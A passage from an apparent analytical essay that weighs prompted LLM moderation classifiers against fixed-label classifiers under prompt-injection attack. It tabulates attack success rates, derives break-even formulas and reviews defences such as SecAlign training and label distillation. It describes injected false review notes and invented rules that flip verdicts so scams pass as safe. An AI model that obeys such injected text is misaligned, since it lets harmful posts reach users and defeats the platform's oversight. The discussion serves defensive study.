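The 50% success rate matters as much as the other figures, so the next table keeps the invented recall figures but replaces the 50% with rates that Birur and colleagues measured.

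| Model and attack | Measured success rate (%) | Break-even share of violating posts |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14, fixed texts | 6.3 | None: the prompted model wins even if all are attacks |
| gpt-6-luna, fixed texts | 20.9 | 53% |
| Jev 1.14, tailored search | 31.6 | 35% |
| gpt-6-luna in chat with high reasoning, tailored search | 59.9 | 19% |
| gpt-6-luna through the Decisions API, tailored search | 88.2 | 13% |

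These rates only illustrate the range, since just 30 of the 240 records came from trust-and-safety tasks. The fixed-text rates also understate what an attacker could do with the most effective of the nine texts.

The calculation leaves out speed, the main reason for using written rules. Suppose a new scam makes up a tenth of violating posts, and the fixed-label classifier misses all of it until the team retrains. Its recall falls from 80% to 72%. If a moderator adds the scam to the prompted classifier's policy and its recall stays at 90%, the break-even at 50% attack success rises from 22% to 40%. It falls back to 22% once the team retrains the fixed-label classifier.

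The assumption that injected text never affects the fixed-label model is generous to that model, since misleading words can change its verdicts too. If an attack reverses a share $c$ of its correct verdicts, the condition becomes

$$a<\frac{q_P-q_F}{q_Pb-q_Fc}$$

when the denominator is positive. With the same recall figures and $b=0.5$, a value of 20% for $c$ raises the break-even from 22% to 34%. Once $c$ passes about 44%, the prompted classifier stays ahead however many people attack.

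The share of attackers may also grow once an attack is known to work, because authors copy its wording from each other. About 1% of the résumés in the largest count contained hidden text, well below every break-even here, but that share is weak evidence about spammers, who can send a thousand messages a day and see which ones arrive. Defences lower $b$, but they also lower $q_P$ if they make the classifier less accurate on clean posts, and a second model call or a round of retraining costs money.

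### Living with the weakness, training it down, or keeping the model off live posts

Some researchers regard the weakness as inherent in any model that reads its task and its material as one stream of text. David C's argument for the National Cyber Security Centre supports this view, as does *Silent Egress*, which attributes the problem to the common practice of mixing trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. Separating the two within the prompt has not been enough so far. The moderator gpt-oss-safeguard keeps its policy in the system message, and Kanwat still got harmful requests past it. An operator who accepts this view should limit the effect of a single wrong verdict, for example by letting the model sort posts for human moderators, as Neumann and colleagues recommend.

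But a prompted classifier can be worth using without a guarantee. With the recall figures above, it does better at any level of attack as long as fewer than about 11% of attacks succeed. Training has produced lower success rates on some benchmarks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on simulated injections. The success rate of injected orders fell from 99.7% to 4.0% on one benchmark and from 95.7% to 0.5% on another. Across eight tests of ordinary ability, the model lost at most 2.7 percentage points.

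The earlier SecAlign recipe had reduced the model's usefulness much more. It always put the simulated injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even a genuine request from the user. Chen and colleagues fixed this by putting about half of the injections at the beginning. This is good evidence that a model can resist injected instructions and still follow legitimate ones, which a classifier with an editable policy has to do.

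It is weaker evidence about false claims. The training injections were unrelated tasks, and invented rules still reversed many correct labels on classifiers trained with SecAlign. Determined attackers can also do better than the attacks in a benchmark. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers succeeded against all 13 models, including a SecAlign model from Meta. Even at the lowest success rate in that contest, 0.5% per attempt, someone with 200 independent tries would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Chen and colleagues call their method an initial step, not a solution.

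Another option is to use the prompted model only to write training labels. When the policy changes, the team has the prompted model label old posts under the new policy. People check a sample of the labels, and the team trains a fixed-label classifier on the rest. That classifier then judges live posts, so their text never enters a prompt. The closest evidence comes from *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, where attacks succeeded four to ten times less often on single-task Jatmo models than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the Jatmo models were not immune.

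A weakness of this approach is that the old posts may contain injected text. If a false review note causes the prompted model to label a hundred scams as safe, the new classifier may learn to treat such notes as a sign of a safe post. The team can reduce this risk by comparing the labels with earlier human decisions and by using posts from before the attack began. Even then, the new classifier will copy some of the prompted model's ordinary mistakes.

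The delay is shorter than with human labelling but longer than with an edited prompt. Until the replacement is ready, a large platform could run the prompted model on the new rule and have people review the posts it clears from accounts that have broken rules before. A small forum may never have enough posts to train its own classifier, so it would have to choose between a prompted model and volunteer moderators.
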